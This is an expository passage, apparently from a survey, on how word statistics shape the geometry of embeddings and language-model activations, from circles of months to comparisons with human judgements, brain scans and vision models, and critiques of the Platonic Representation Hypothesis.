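Suppose the only words are winter, spring, summer and autumn, and winter's row in the table is (0.9, 0.1, −0.5, 0.1). This means that "winter" occurs near another "winter" about 2.6 times as often as chance predicts, near "spring" and "autumn" slightly more often than chance, and near "summer" only 0.6 times as often. Suppose also that co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Spring's row then contains the same numbers moved along by one place, (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, −0.5), and the other two rows continue the pattern. The table has four eigenvectors:

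| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

We can check the first eigenvector by multiplying winter's row by it, which gives 0.9 × 0.71 + (−0.5) × (−0.71) = 0.99, or 1.4 × 0.71. The first two eigenvectors are a cosine wave and a sine wave, each sampled four times a year. Multiplying them by √1.4 puts winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). The seasons lie on a circle of radius 0.84, in calendar order.

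The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.6 gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues also found this saddle in the vectors for the months.

Karkada and colleagues call the assumption that only the interval matters translation symmetry, and they prove that it always produces sine and cosine waves for evenly spaced words on a cycle. But symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the circle will be the most prominent pattern. If writers contrasted winter with summer so often that winter's row was (0.9, −0.2, 0.3, −0.2), the alternating eigenvector would have an eigenvalue of 1.6, while the two that make the circle would each have an eigenvalue of 0.6. The leading component would then separate winter and summer from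 spring and autumn. The circle comes first if words co-occur less the further apart they are. Karkada and colleagues found this pattern for months and years in Wikipedia, where co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially.

### Rippled curves and straight axes

Years don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve instead of a circle. Each coordinate is again a wave, and slower waves have larger amplitudes, so the two leading components form a smooth arc. The faster waves in the remaining components add ripples to it.

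Waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from the vectors, although no coordinate increases steadily with either. Half a sine wave, from trough to crest, is almost a straight line, so predicting position from it gives an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.61 for a full wave. When the words are years, the slowest wave completes between half a cycle and a full one, depending on how quickly co-occurrence falls off. A probe can add faster waves to correct the remaining error. A few slow waves are enough for a high R² but not for correct ordering within countries, which fits Barenholtz's finding that the Llama-2 map had a high R² but poor ordering within countries.

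For places, the waves extend in two directions. Karkada and colleagues built a model in which the co-occurrence of two American states depends only on the distance between their centres. Its leading components varied slowly across the country, as did those of word vectors from Wikipedia and activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. The predicted shapes for months and years also matched both the word vectors and the activations. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the evidence for language models is the match between the predictions and the activations.

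### Deleting the months from one another's company

The months form a circle even without the co-occurrences that come from texts listing them in order or giving dates close together. Karkada and colleagues tested this with a table of co-occurrences for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia. They set the normalised co-occurrence of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred near one another exactly as often as chance predicts, and calculated vectors with 1,000 coordinates from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving "May" aside, because the word is also a verb), and the dot products of their vectors came close to the deleted co-occurrences.

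This is possible because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The rows for December and January therefore remain similar even when the entry directly linking the two months is zero. In Karkada and colleagues' mathematical model, each word's probability peaks at a particular time of year, tᵢ. If two words depend on each other only through the season, their co-occurrence depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ, which is the symmetry that produces a circle.

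The model also explains why the deletion has so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, but the deletion changes only 144 entries out of 625 million. Vectors with all 25,000 coordinates would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros. With only 1,000 coordinates, the vectors can't reproduce every detail of the table, so the strong seasonal pattern determines the values they give for the deleted entries.

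Karkada and colleagues confirmed this by calculating vectors from much smaller tables. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle can therefore be reconstructed from what people write about seasonal topics such as skiing and beaches, and doesn't depend on them reciting the calendar.

### Parallelograms from independent attributes

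The same approach can explain why king minus man plus woman lands near queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal, and female or male. In this model, each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by one factor if they have the same value for it and by another if they don't, regardless of their other attributes.

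Suppose that sharing a gender multiplies co-occurrence by 1.6 and differing in gender by 0.4, while the factors for royalty are 1.8 and 0.2. "King" and "queen" then occur together 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 times as often as chance predicts. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each attribute contributes separately to the table and gets a coordinate of its own. Half the logarithm of 1.8/0.2 is 1.10, and its square root is 1.05. The same calculation for gender gives 0.83. Writing royalty first and counting female as positive, we get:

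- king = (1.05, −0.83)
- man = (−1.05, −0.83)
- woman = (−1.05, 0.83)
- queen = (1.05, 0.83)

King minus man plus woman is (1.05, 0.83), which is exactly queen.

Without the logarithm, the table also has an eigenvector for the product of the two attributes. Its values are −1 for king, +1 for man, −1 for woman and +1 for queen, up to a common factor. On this coordinate, king minus man plus woman gives −3 instead of queen's +1, so the four words no longer form a parallelogram. This explains why analogies work better with vectors built from the logarithm of co-occurrence, and why adding coordinates can make analogies worse with vectors built from the raw ratios.

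The parallelograms, like the circle, persist without the co-occurrences of the word pairs that illustrate them. Korchinski and colleagues took a table of word co-occurrences in Wikipedia and set the entries for all the pairs in an analogy family to zero, which barely reduced accuracy on that family. The difference between "king" and "queen" also appears in how often each occurs near "he", "actress" or "daughter", and those entries remain. In simulations, the analogies also survived random noise in the table and the removal of 85% of the words.

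Many real words, however, have several meanings, and some attributes, such as being a mammal, make sense only for words that already have another, such as being an animal. The theory predicts exact parallelograms only where attributes act independently, which may partly explain why the analogy method works well for some relations and badly for others.

### Structure that appears and then fades

In these theories, words get similar vectors because they occur with the same other words. But language models predict the next word from long contexts, and a long context almost never occurs twice. A model therefore usually sees each context with only one next word, so two contexts rarely share a list of possible continuations that could make their vectors similar. The theory of neural collapse even predicts that a network trained for long enough on equally common labels will represent all of them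 at equal distances from one another, so that cars are as far from trucks as from dogs.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this conflict in small artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 examples consists of an arbitrary number, a shade and a variety of shape, such as "768 dark_red small_circle", and the model has to predict one of eight labels, here RED_CIRCLE. Under the training objective, RED_CIRCLE is no closer to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR. Yet after 30 passes through the data, examples that shared a colour or a shape had more similar representations than examples that shared neither. After 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened in the largest model and its last layer had moved towards equal spacing, though earlier layers could still show the semantic structure.

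Some word statistics remain in this experiment, because "dark_red" occurs only with the four red labels. The results therefore show only that meaning-like structure doesn't require different contexts to share a next word, not that it can arise without any statistical pattern. They also show that a network can lose the structure in its last layer as it fits its training labels more closely. Finding equally spaced labels there wouldn't show that the network had never distinguished colours from shapes. How far this applies to large language models is unclear, because they don't go through the same text thousands of times.

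### What high dimension gives for free

Some reported geometry doesn't even require word statistics, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

Departures from a right angle are more informative. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) uses pairs of antonyms to find 32 directions in Llama models, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. If these directions were at right angles and equally long, any three components would account for about 9% of their variation. The three leading components account for more than 45% in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33% in one with 70 billion.

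Park and colleagues reported a more specific pattern of right angles. They took more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and calculated a vector for each concept from the vectors a language model uses to score words at its last step. Their theory implies that the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", because changing what kind of animal a text is about should not change whether it is about an animal. The members of a category, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, should form a polytope, a solid with a corner for each member. They found both patterns in Gemma and Llama 3.

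Critics then ran the same code on cases where the patterns should mean nothing, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes. They found the right angles and the polytopes in categories of random words, and even after they had replaced the model's word vectors with random, untrained ones. Joy and sadness also appeared to be unrelated instead of opposed. (Park and colleagues answered that some contexts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two need not be opposed under their measure.)

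The polytopes are easier to explain. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which random points in thousands of dimensions practically never do. One reader who repeated the test with random words also got polytopes, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those for animals, so a polytope's size may contain some information even though its shape does not.

High dimension alone doesn't produce the right angles. Suppose a parent vector p and a child vector c are equally long and at right angles, as two random vectors nearly would be. The difference c − p then includes all of −p, so its cosine with p is −0.71.

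What can produce the right angle is that the parent category includes the child. Give toaster, penguin and jelly the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the category's vector be their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Toaster minus the category is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Multiplying this by the category's vector gives 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, a right angle, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues' method makes such cases more likely because it includes a step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors spread out equally in all directions and pushes them towards right angles with one another. (The critique gives a similar example but adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which does not produce a right angle. With averages, the argument works.)

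In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, one of Park's team agreed that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines. Park and colleagues added several in October 2024. When they paired concepts with random parents, the right angles disappeared, as the calculation with c and p would suggest. When they shuffled the word vectors but left the categories nested, the right angles remained, so nesting alone can produce them. They then estimated each parent and its child from separate sets of words. The shuffled vectors lost their right angles but the real ones kept them, which is the best evidence that the pattern is related to meaning.

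Even this remainder may come from word statistics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and derived the geometry that results. Suppose that flower, tree, bird and fish each have a normalised co-occurrence of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their kingdom and 0.1 with each word in the other kingdom. The pattern that separates plants from animals, (1, 1, −1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3. The patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish each have an eigenvalue of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Broad distinctions therefore appear in the leading components and finer ones in later components.

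Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec-style vectors and in the word vectors of Gemma 2B, across many parts of WordNet. They then applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors they had calculated only from a smooth curve relating co-occurrence to distance in WordNet. Parents were again nearly at right angles to the differences between child and parent, and shuffled parents were not. Nava and Wyart conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results support the weaker claim that word statistics are enough to produce the pattern, but don't rule out that a language model's training also favours it because it is useful.

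### The argument from word statistics

These findings support an argument against inferring understanding from geometry. A program that only compresses a table of word counts will place the months on a circle, and few people would say that it understands the calendar. A language model trained on similar text can learn the same statistics, and probably does so early, since several studies cited by Karkada and colleagues found that such models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. We should therefore expect the circle whether or not the model understands anything, so the circle's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The argument removes one reason for thinking that language models have understanding, but it doesn't show that they lack it.

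One reply is that text has these statistics because the world has this structure. People write about skiing in December because it snows then where they live, and the seasons recur because the Earth goes round the Sun. In the model that explains the deletion test, the time of year is the common cause of all the seasonal co-occurrences, and a word's position on the circle is an estimate of its time of year. On this view, word statistics are how information about the seasons reached the network, and the circle can still be about the seasons. Karkada and colleagues themselves write that language models evidently develop "a form of perceptual grounding", since they arrange colours in a wheel without having seen any.

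Neuroscience gives the reply some support. Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are, fire in patterns that look like a few overlapping waves. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict an animal's next position from its past paths would develop similar patterns for the same mathematical reasons. If so, an animal's map of its surroundings would also come from statistics, which would be a poor reason to deny that it is a map.

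However, the reply applies to word2vec as much as to a language model. If a circle that comes indirectly from the seasons were enough for understanding, word2vec would understand the calendar too. The reply can therefore help show that the geometry is about the world, but showing that the model understands requires a further argument.

In two cases where the text and the world differ, the geometry follows the text. The curve of years has kinks at the world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years, even though time passed at the same rate then as before. In Gemma 2 2B, the years 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because the model processes years digit by digit. The route from the world to the representation therefore introduces distortions, but a distorted representation can still represent the world.

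The circle of months is good evidence that a network has learned something about the months, because we wouldn't expect a network with random weights to put them in calendar order, but it is poor evidence that the network has learned more than word statistics. To show that it has, researchers need properties that the statistics don't supply. One candidate is the use of context. Given the word "May" alone, Gemma 2 2B places it off the circle, probably because "may" is also a verb. When the word follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer, which can't happen to a static vector.

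Another candidate is the direction of a relation. Every square is a rectangle, but not every rectangle is a square. Co-occurrence is symmetric, since "square" occurs near "rectangle" as often as "rectangle" occurs near "square". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether language models represent such one-way relations between mathematical concepts. Each concept vector was a model's average activation on texts about that concept, minus the average over all concepts. The vectors reflected how closely two concepts are related, but word statistics from the same texts did so at least as well, and this pattern disappeared when Gangloff removed what the word statistics could predict. Neither the vectors nor the word statistics showed which of two concepts includes the other.

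The models' activations did contain related information. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones, and tested it on kinds of structure that were not in its training data. The hardest false statements were near misses, such as the claim that a particular non-abelian group is abelian. The probe's AUC on these was about 0.85 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 32 billion. A probe that used only the words of the statements did worse than chance on new kinds of structure.

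That comparison favours the language models, because a short statement contains much less information than the models' training text, where the name of the group may often occur near "non-abelian". Even so, the result is evidence that the distances between concept vectors do not capture everything a model represents. Those distances contained nothing beyond word statistics, while a probe on the same models found distinctions that the distances missed.

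## Comparing models' similarity structure with that of people, brains and other models

A circle of months has only twelve points, in a known order. Researchers can test far more of a model's geometry by comparing which things it represents as similar with the similarities found in people's judgements of objects, scans of brain activity, or the activations of a model trained on photographs. A match is then less likely to be due to chance, though word statistics may still explain it.

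### Two ways to compare spaces

Models, brain scans and colour charts have no coordinates in common. A language model may represent a word with 4,096 numbers, a brain scan gives thousands of measurements, and a colour chart uses only three numbers for each colour. Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, therefore compares the similarities between items within each space instead of their coordinates.

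The invented vectors for dog, cat and chair had cosines of 0.96 (dog–cat), 0.48 (dog–chair) and 0.36 (cat–chair). Suppose people rate the similarity of these pairs at 9, 1 and 2 out of 10. A common score for comparing the two orderings is Kendall's τ. To calculate it, take the pairs two at a time, count how often the cosines and ratings give the same order, subtract how often they give opposite orders, and divide by the number of comparisons. Dog–cat ranks first in both orderings, but dog–chair ranks above cat–chair by cosine and below it by rating, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The score averages 0 for unrelated orderings and is 1 for identical ones. Three items are too few to show anything, because a random ordering of three pairs would match perfectly one time in six.

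Rotating or rescaling a space doesn't change the cosines between its vectors, so these differences don't affect the comparison. But the result depends on how the researcher measures similarity, and Park and colleagues pointed out that a language model's predictions don't determine the angles between its word vectors.

The other common method learns a linear map from one space to the other and tests it on new items. Such a map is a linear probe with several outputs, and it has the same weakness. It can discard most of the coordinates and stretch the rest, so it may succeed even if the two spaces have quite different shapes. For example, a linear map can send the vectors for dog, cat and chair to any three points, including three where the dog is closer to the chair than to the cat. Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve every distance, so a good fit is better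 evidence that the shapes match.

### Colour words and colour perception

Colour is a natural test for models trained only on text, because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. The CIELAB colour space gives each colour three coordinates (lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow), and distances in it roughly match perceived differences. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with a model's vectors for 18 common colour words. They placed each word in CIELAB at the average position of the colour samples that people had given that name. To get the word's vector, they averaged the model's activations over a set of sentences that was the same for every word except for the colour word itself.

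For BERT's best layer, τ was 0.24, so about 62% of the comparisons agreed. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, no correlation was significant, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the match came from broad groups, such as violet being close to purple and pink but far from olive and grey. The order within these groups did not match consistently. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well.

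BERT did better than raw co-occurrence statistics, which scored 0.11 to 0.17, but so did fastText's static embeddings, which scored 0.23. A model therefore hardly needs context to learn whatever these 18 words show about colour.

The linear maps scored much higher, with a selectivity of 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for fastText, but the design makes these figures hard to interpret. Abdou and colleagues represented each colour sample by the average of the vectors for the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people had used each word. A sample that some people called green and others blue therefore got a vector between those for "green" and "blue". Even if the word vectors were random, a linear map could recover the mixture of names, and the mixture narrows down the colour. The control task would not rule this out, because shuffling the colours also breaks the link between colours and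 names.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, used a different method to test colour words. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with about 60 colour codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, and the colours' names. Most of these examples came from one region of the colour range, such as shades of red. They then asked GPT-3 to name colours from other regions. For directions, the prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a direction such as "north" or "east", and the test used directions left out of the prompt.

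GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set of colours or directions. If the grids labelled "north" have their 1 on the right, "south" should go with a 1 on the left, although web pages are unlikely to use the words that way. In a scrambled version, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations between the names. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of three answers was right.

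| GPT-3 | Original | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Cardinal directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Left, right, top and similar | 64% | 65% | 21% |

Rotation made no difference to the scores, but scrambling lowered them sharply. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a look-up table of memorised pairs could not produce this pattern. Copying the name of the nearest colour code in the prompt could produce some of it, because the scoring accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red", so copying would get some colours right whether or not they were rotated. However, Patel and Pavlick found the same trends when they required an exact match, and copying can't help with directions that never appear in the prompt. The smaller models in the study, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did little better on the original colours than on the scrambled ones.

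The test is good evidence that GPT-3 could use the relations between these words, but less direct evidence about geometry, since Patel and Pavlick looked only at the model's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite research on colour and direction as evidence that a model's internal states mirror the structure of what they represent. That conclusion also requires evidence from the activations, and the match was modest in the study that examined them.

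### Which object is the odd one out?

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* includes the largest record of human similarity judgements for everyday objects. People looked at photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. If someone picks the chair from a dog, a cat and a chair, that counts as evidence that dogs and cats are similar. The collection has 4.70 million such judgements, covering 1,854 objects.

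In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices from models about the same number of objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Du and colleagues used the choices to calculate 66 coordinates for each object, so that objects the models tended to keep together had similar coordinates. Many of the coordinates had an obvious interpretation, such as being related to animals, and the objects formed clusters like those in human data.

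These 66 coordinates summarise the models' answers, not their activations. They show that the models sort objects much as people do, but the same choices could come from many different internal arrangements.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used the activations themselves. They gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a few descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the activation from which the model would predict "moon" as its representation of the moon. For each set of three objects, they paired the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out.

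| Vectors | Correlation with ratings of word pairs | Correct category | Correct odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.46 | 78% | 43.5% |
| Separate vectors for each word sense | 0.51 | 85% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 91% | 52.4% |

Guessing would get a third of the odd-one-out choices right. Xu and colleagues estimated that no method could get more than 67.7% right, because people disagree with one another. Llama 3's accuracy was therefore about 56% of the way from guessing to this ceiling, compared with 48% for the sense vectors and 30% for fastText. The language model's advantage is much clearer for the ratings of word pairs, where static embeddings tend to score associated words as similar even when they aren't.

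Xu and colleagues' ceiling already allows for noise in the human data, so noise does not explain the shortfall. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a vision model trained on human choices reached 61.7%, where a similar ceiling was 66.7%. Llama 3 did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. When Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the human similarity structure from its activations, the largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape.

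People can see these properties in a photograph, but a verbal description often omits them. Xu and colleagues suggest that text may be an inefficient source of such information or may lack it entirely, and note that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour. It may also be that the model has learned the colours of many objects but a short description doesn't bring them into the activation. A richer prompt could help separate these explanations. However, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that people's similarity judgements for words and pictures converge, and that models based on language models accounted for these judgements best.

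### Finding a word from a brain scan

Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, tried to use brain activity to identify the word a person was reading. One of their datasets came from eight people who read part of a Harry Potter book in a scanner. Li and colleagues used about 950 examples to learn a linear map from the scans to a language model's vectors. They then applied the map to scans for new words and checked whether the right word was among the ten nearest to the predicted point.

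With the best models this happened about 25% of the time. Guessing among the 1,291 words would succeed 0.8% of the time, and fastText vectors reached 6.4%. Larger models generally did better, and Procrustes analysis showed the same trend, so the maps did not succeed only by stretching the space.

Some of the advantage over fastText may come from the words' shared context in the story rather than their meanings. Brain scans are slow, so Li and colleagues blended the measurements from the seconds around each word. The language model's vector for a word also depended on the sentence around it. Words from the same passage may therefore have similar vectors in both spaces even if their meanings differ, and fastText's static vectors can't benefit from this.

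Direct comparisons of similarities usually give much smaller numbers. Ramidi and Scharp describe one by He and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people listened to stories. The correlation between brain and model similarities was 0.086 for ELMo, which takes context into account, and 0.057 for fastText. Even for ELMo, the model similarities account for less than 1% of the variation in the brain similarities. The ordering of the models may be informative, but agreement this weak hardly supports the claim that a brain and a model organise meaning in the same way.

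### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If language models, vision models and brains agree to some extent, they may all be approaching the same structure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, a photograph of a snowy street and a sentence about the street are two shadows of the same scene.

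Huh and colleagues' main experiment used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the average share of picture-caption pairs that the two lists have in common. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

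The highest agreement between language and vision was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the agreement is about sixteen times what chance predicts. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument similar to the explanation of the months. Some training methods teach a network to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under ideal conditions, the dot product of two observations' vectors then depends only on how often they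 occur together compared with chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do. A network trained on the pictures and one trained on the descriptions then learn the same dot products, and hence the same geometry up to rotation.

Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. They found that agreement increased with more detailed captions, as their argument implies. They also calculated vectors for colours from how often the colours occur near each other in photographs, and got roughly the same arrangement as from text and from human perception.

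*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives further predictions from the hypothesis. If brains share the same representation of reality, larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models trained on both text and images should match brain activity better. Li and colleagues' results fit the prediction about size, though larger models may match better just because they capture the statistics of stories better.

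### Why larger models look more alike than they are

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Common similarity measures tend to give higher scores to wider networks, which have more coordinates per vector, and to deeper networks, which have more layers, even if the representations are unrelated.

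The effect of width is easiest to see in centred kernel alignment, or CKA. This measure lists the similarities between all the inputs in each model, including each input's similarity to itself, and calculates the cosine between the two lists. In a very wide network, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each input is similar only to itself. If this is true of both models, the lists agree even though neither contains any meaningful pattern. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d coordinates and n inputs, the score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.43 for vectors with 768 coordinates and 0.80 for vectors with 4,096. (Real activations are less evenly spread than random vectors, so the inflation is usually smaller.)

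Deeper models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 32 layers give 1,024. If the scores were independent and varied only by chance, the highest score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average with 100 comparisons and about 3.2 with 1,024. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

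Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and found the threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

where s is the original score, and it is 0 if s is below t. Suppose that CKA is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.75. The calibrated score is then only 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. If the share of common neighbours is 0.16 and the threshold 0.02, calibration lowers it only to 0.14.

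Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the best fit by rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the global trend largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 does not rule out a weaker trend.

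The overlap in neighbours remains after the correction partly because chance has little effect on it. The expected overlap for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items, regardless of the models' width. This explains why the measure is reliable, but not why the models agree on neighbours. Two models can put beagles next to terriers and vans next to lorries, while one puts dogs fairly close to vehicles and the other puts them far away. With ten neighbours each among 1,024 pictures, only about 1% of the other pictures count as neighbours, so most of a global score depends on comparisons like the one between beagles and vans. Pictures and captions may contain plenty of evidence that beagles resemble terriers, but very little about exactly how far a beagle should be from a van. Gröger and colleagues treat the reason as an open question.

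They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models increasingly agree on which things are neighbours as the models improve. The distances don't match, even between nearby points. The new hypothesis is weaker, since two spaces with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Tests with video models gave similar results, except that the smaller ones showed no clear trend.

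### Matching pictures to words without any pairs

A stricter test of shared structure is to hide which pictures belong to which word and try to recover the pairing from similarities alone. Suppose three unlabelled groups of pictures, A, B and C, have cosines of 0.9 (A–B), 0.5 (A–C) and 0.3 (B–C). The pairing that best fits the cosines for dog, cat and chair is A with dog, B with cat and C with chair. Ten groups allow 3,628,800 pairings, which a computer can still check one by one.

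Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues did this for ten kinds of object and, in the best cases, matched all ten correctly. They also used a faster method to build an image classifier without any paired examples. It classified 51.1% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten kinds of object, where guessing would get 10%. This is better evidence than a learned map, because the method had no correct pairs to fit. It also shows that partial agreement can be enough to identify things, at least when there are few of them and they differ a lot. Telling apart hundreds of similar objects would be much harder.

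Ramidi and Scharp use such results to argue for a "Representational Alignment Hypothesis" that separately trained representations of text, images, sounds and brain activity share an underlying geometry. They treat success with simple linear maps as a sign that the spaces are nearly identical in structure. But these maps can discard or stretch coordinates, so their success doesn't show that the spaces are nearly identical, and Gröger and colleagues' results are evidence that the global geometries of text and images are not. The part of the hypothesis about neighbours is much better supported.

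### Shared data, shared training or a shared world

Convergence has at least three possible explanations. The models may have learned from overlapping data, similar training may have led them to similar solutions, or they may have picked up the structure of the same world. These explanations can all be partly true, since the world helps to shape the data. Each predicts some agreement, so finding agreement does little to favour one over the others.

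Overlapping data is a serious possible explanation for agreement even between text models and image models. People choose what to photograph and what to write about for many of the same reasons, and they often publish the two together. Huh and colleagues report that vision models trained with captions agree more with language models than other vision models do, and that this agreement fell after further training to assign pictures to fixed categories. A good test would reduce the overlap while keeping the amount of data the same. For example, researchers could train one model on text from a single community and the other on pictures from automatic cameras in another part of the world. If the agreement disappeared, overlapping data would be the better explanation.

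Researchers could test the influence of training by changing the network's design and its task while keeping the data fixed. They could also keep the training fixed and scramble the data so that it no longer reflected anything real. If the networks' representations still matched, the cause would be the training or whatever regularities the scrambling had left. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to suspect the training. It analyses a simplified network in which perfect convergence can occur, and proves that most of the best solutions to the training task don't share a representation. Solving the task is therefore not enough to explain why such networks converge, and something in the training must favour the shared solutions.

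To show that the world is responsible, researchers would have to vary it separately from the other two. They could do this in a simulation by changing how its objects behave and checking whether models trained on pictures of it and models trained on descriptions of it change in the same way. Outside simulations, they can look for cases where the data distort the facts. For example, the curve of years in Karkada and colleagues' word vectors bends at the world wars, which favours the data as the explanation in that case. There is no reason to expect the same bend in a model trained on physical measurements, such as daily temperatures.

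Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that convergence would not show that models represent reality, even if the world caused the convergence. Measures of agreement show that two systems organise their inputs similarly, but not what their internal states are about. Landau and Keren base this on the disjunction problem, which is that a state can correlate with many things at once and the correlations don't settle which it represents. (Li and colleagues discuss a related worry, Newman's objection, that it is trivial to say some matching relation exists.) To find out what a state represents, Landau and Keren want researchers to study what it does inside a model and how it contributes to the model's success at a task.

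Their objection counts against the claim that models are discovering the true structure of reality. They accept that it doesn't rule out the more modest claim that different models converge on similar statistics of whatever produces their data. Ramidi and Scharp, who also reject the Platonic conclusion, add that all the data comes from people on Earth, so the shared structure may reflect human brains and surroundings. For example, CIELAB describes how colours look to human eyes, and people build cameras to produce pictures that look right to those eyes. If text, photographs and CIELAB all give the same arrangement of colours, that arrangement may reflect human vision rather than anything in light itself.

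## Using distances between representations to explain behaviour

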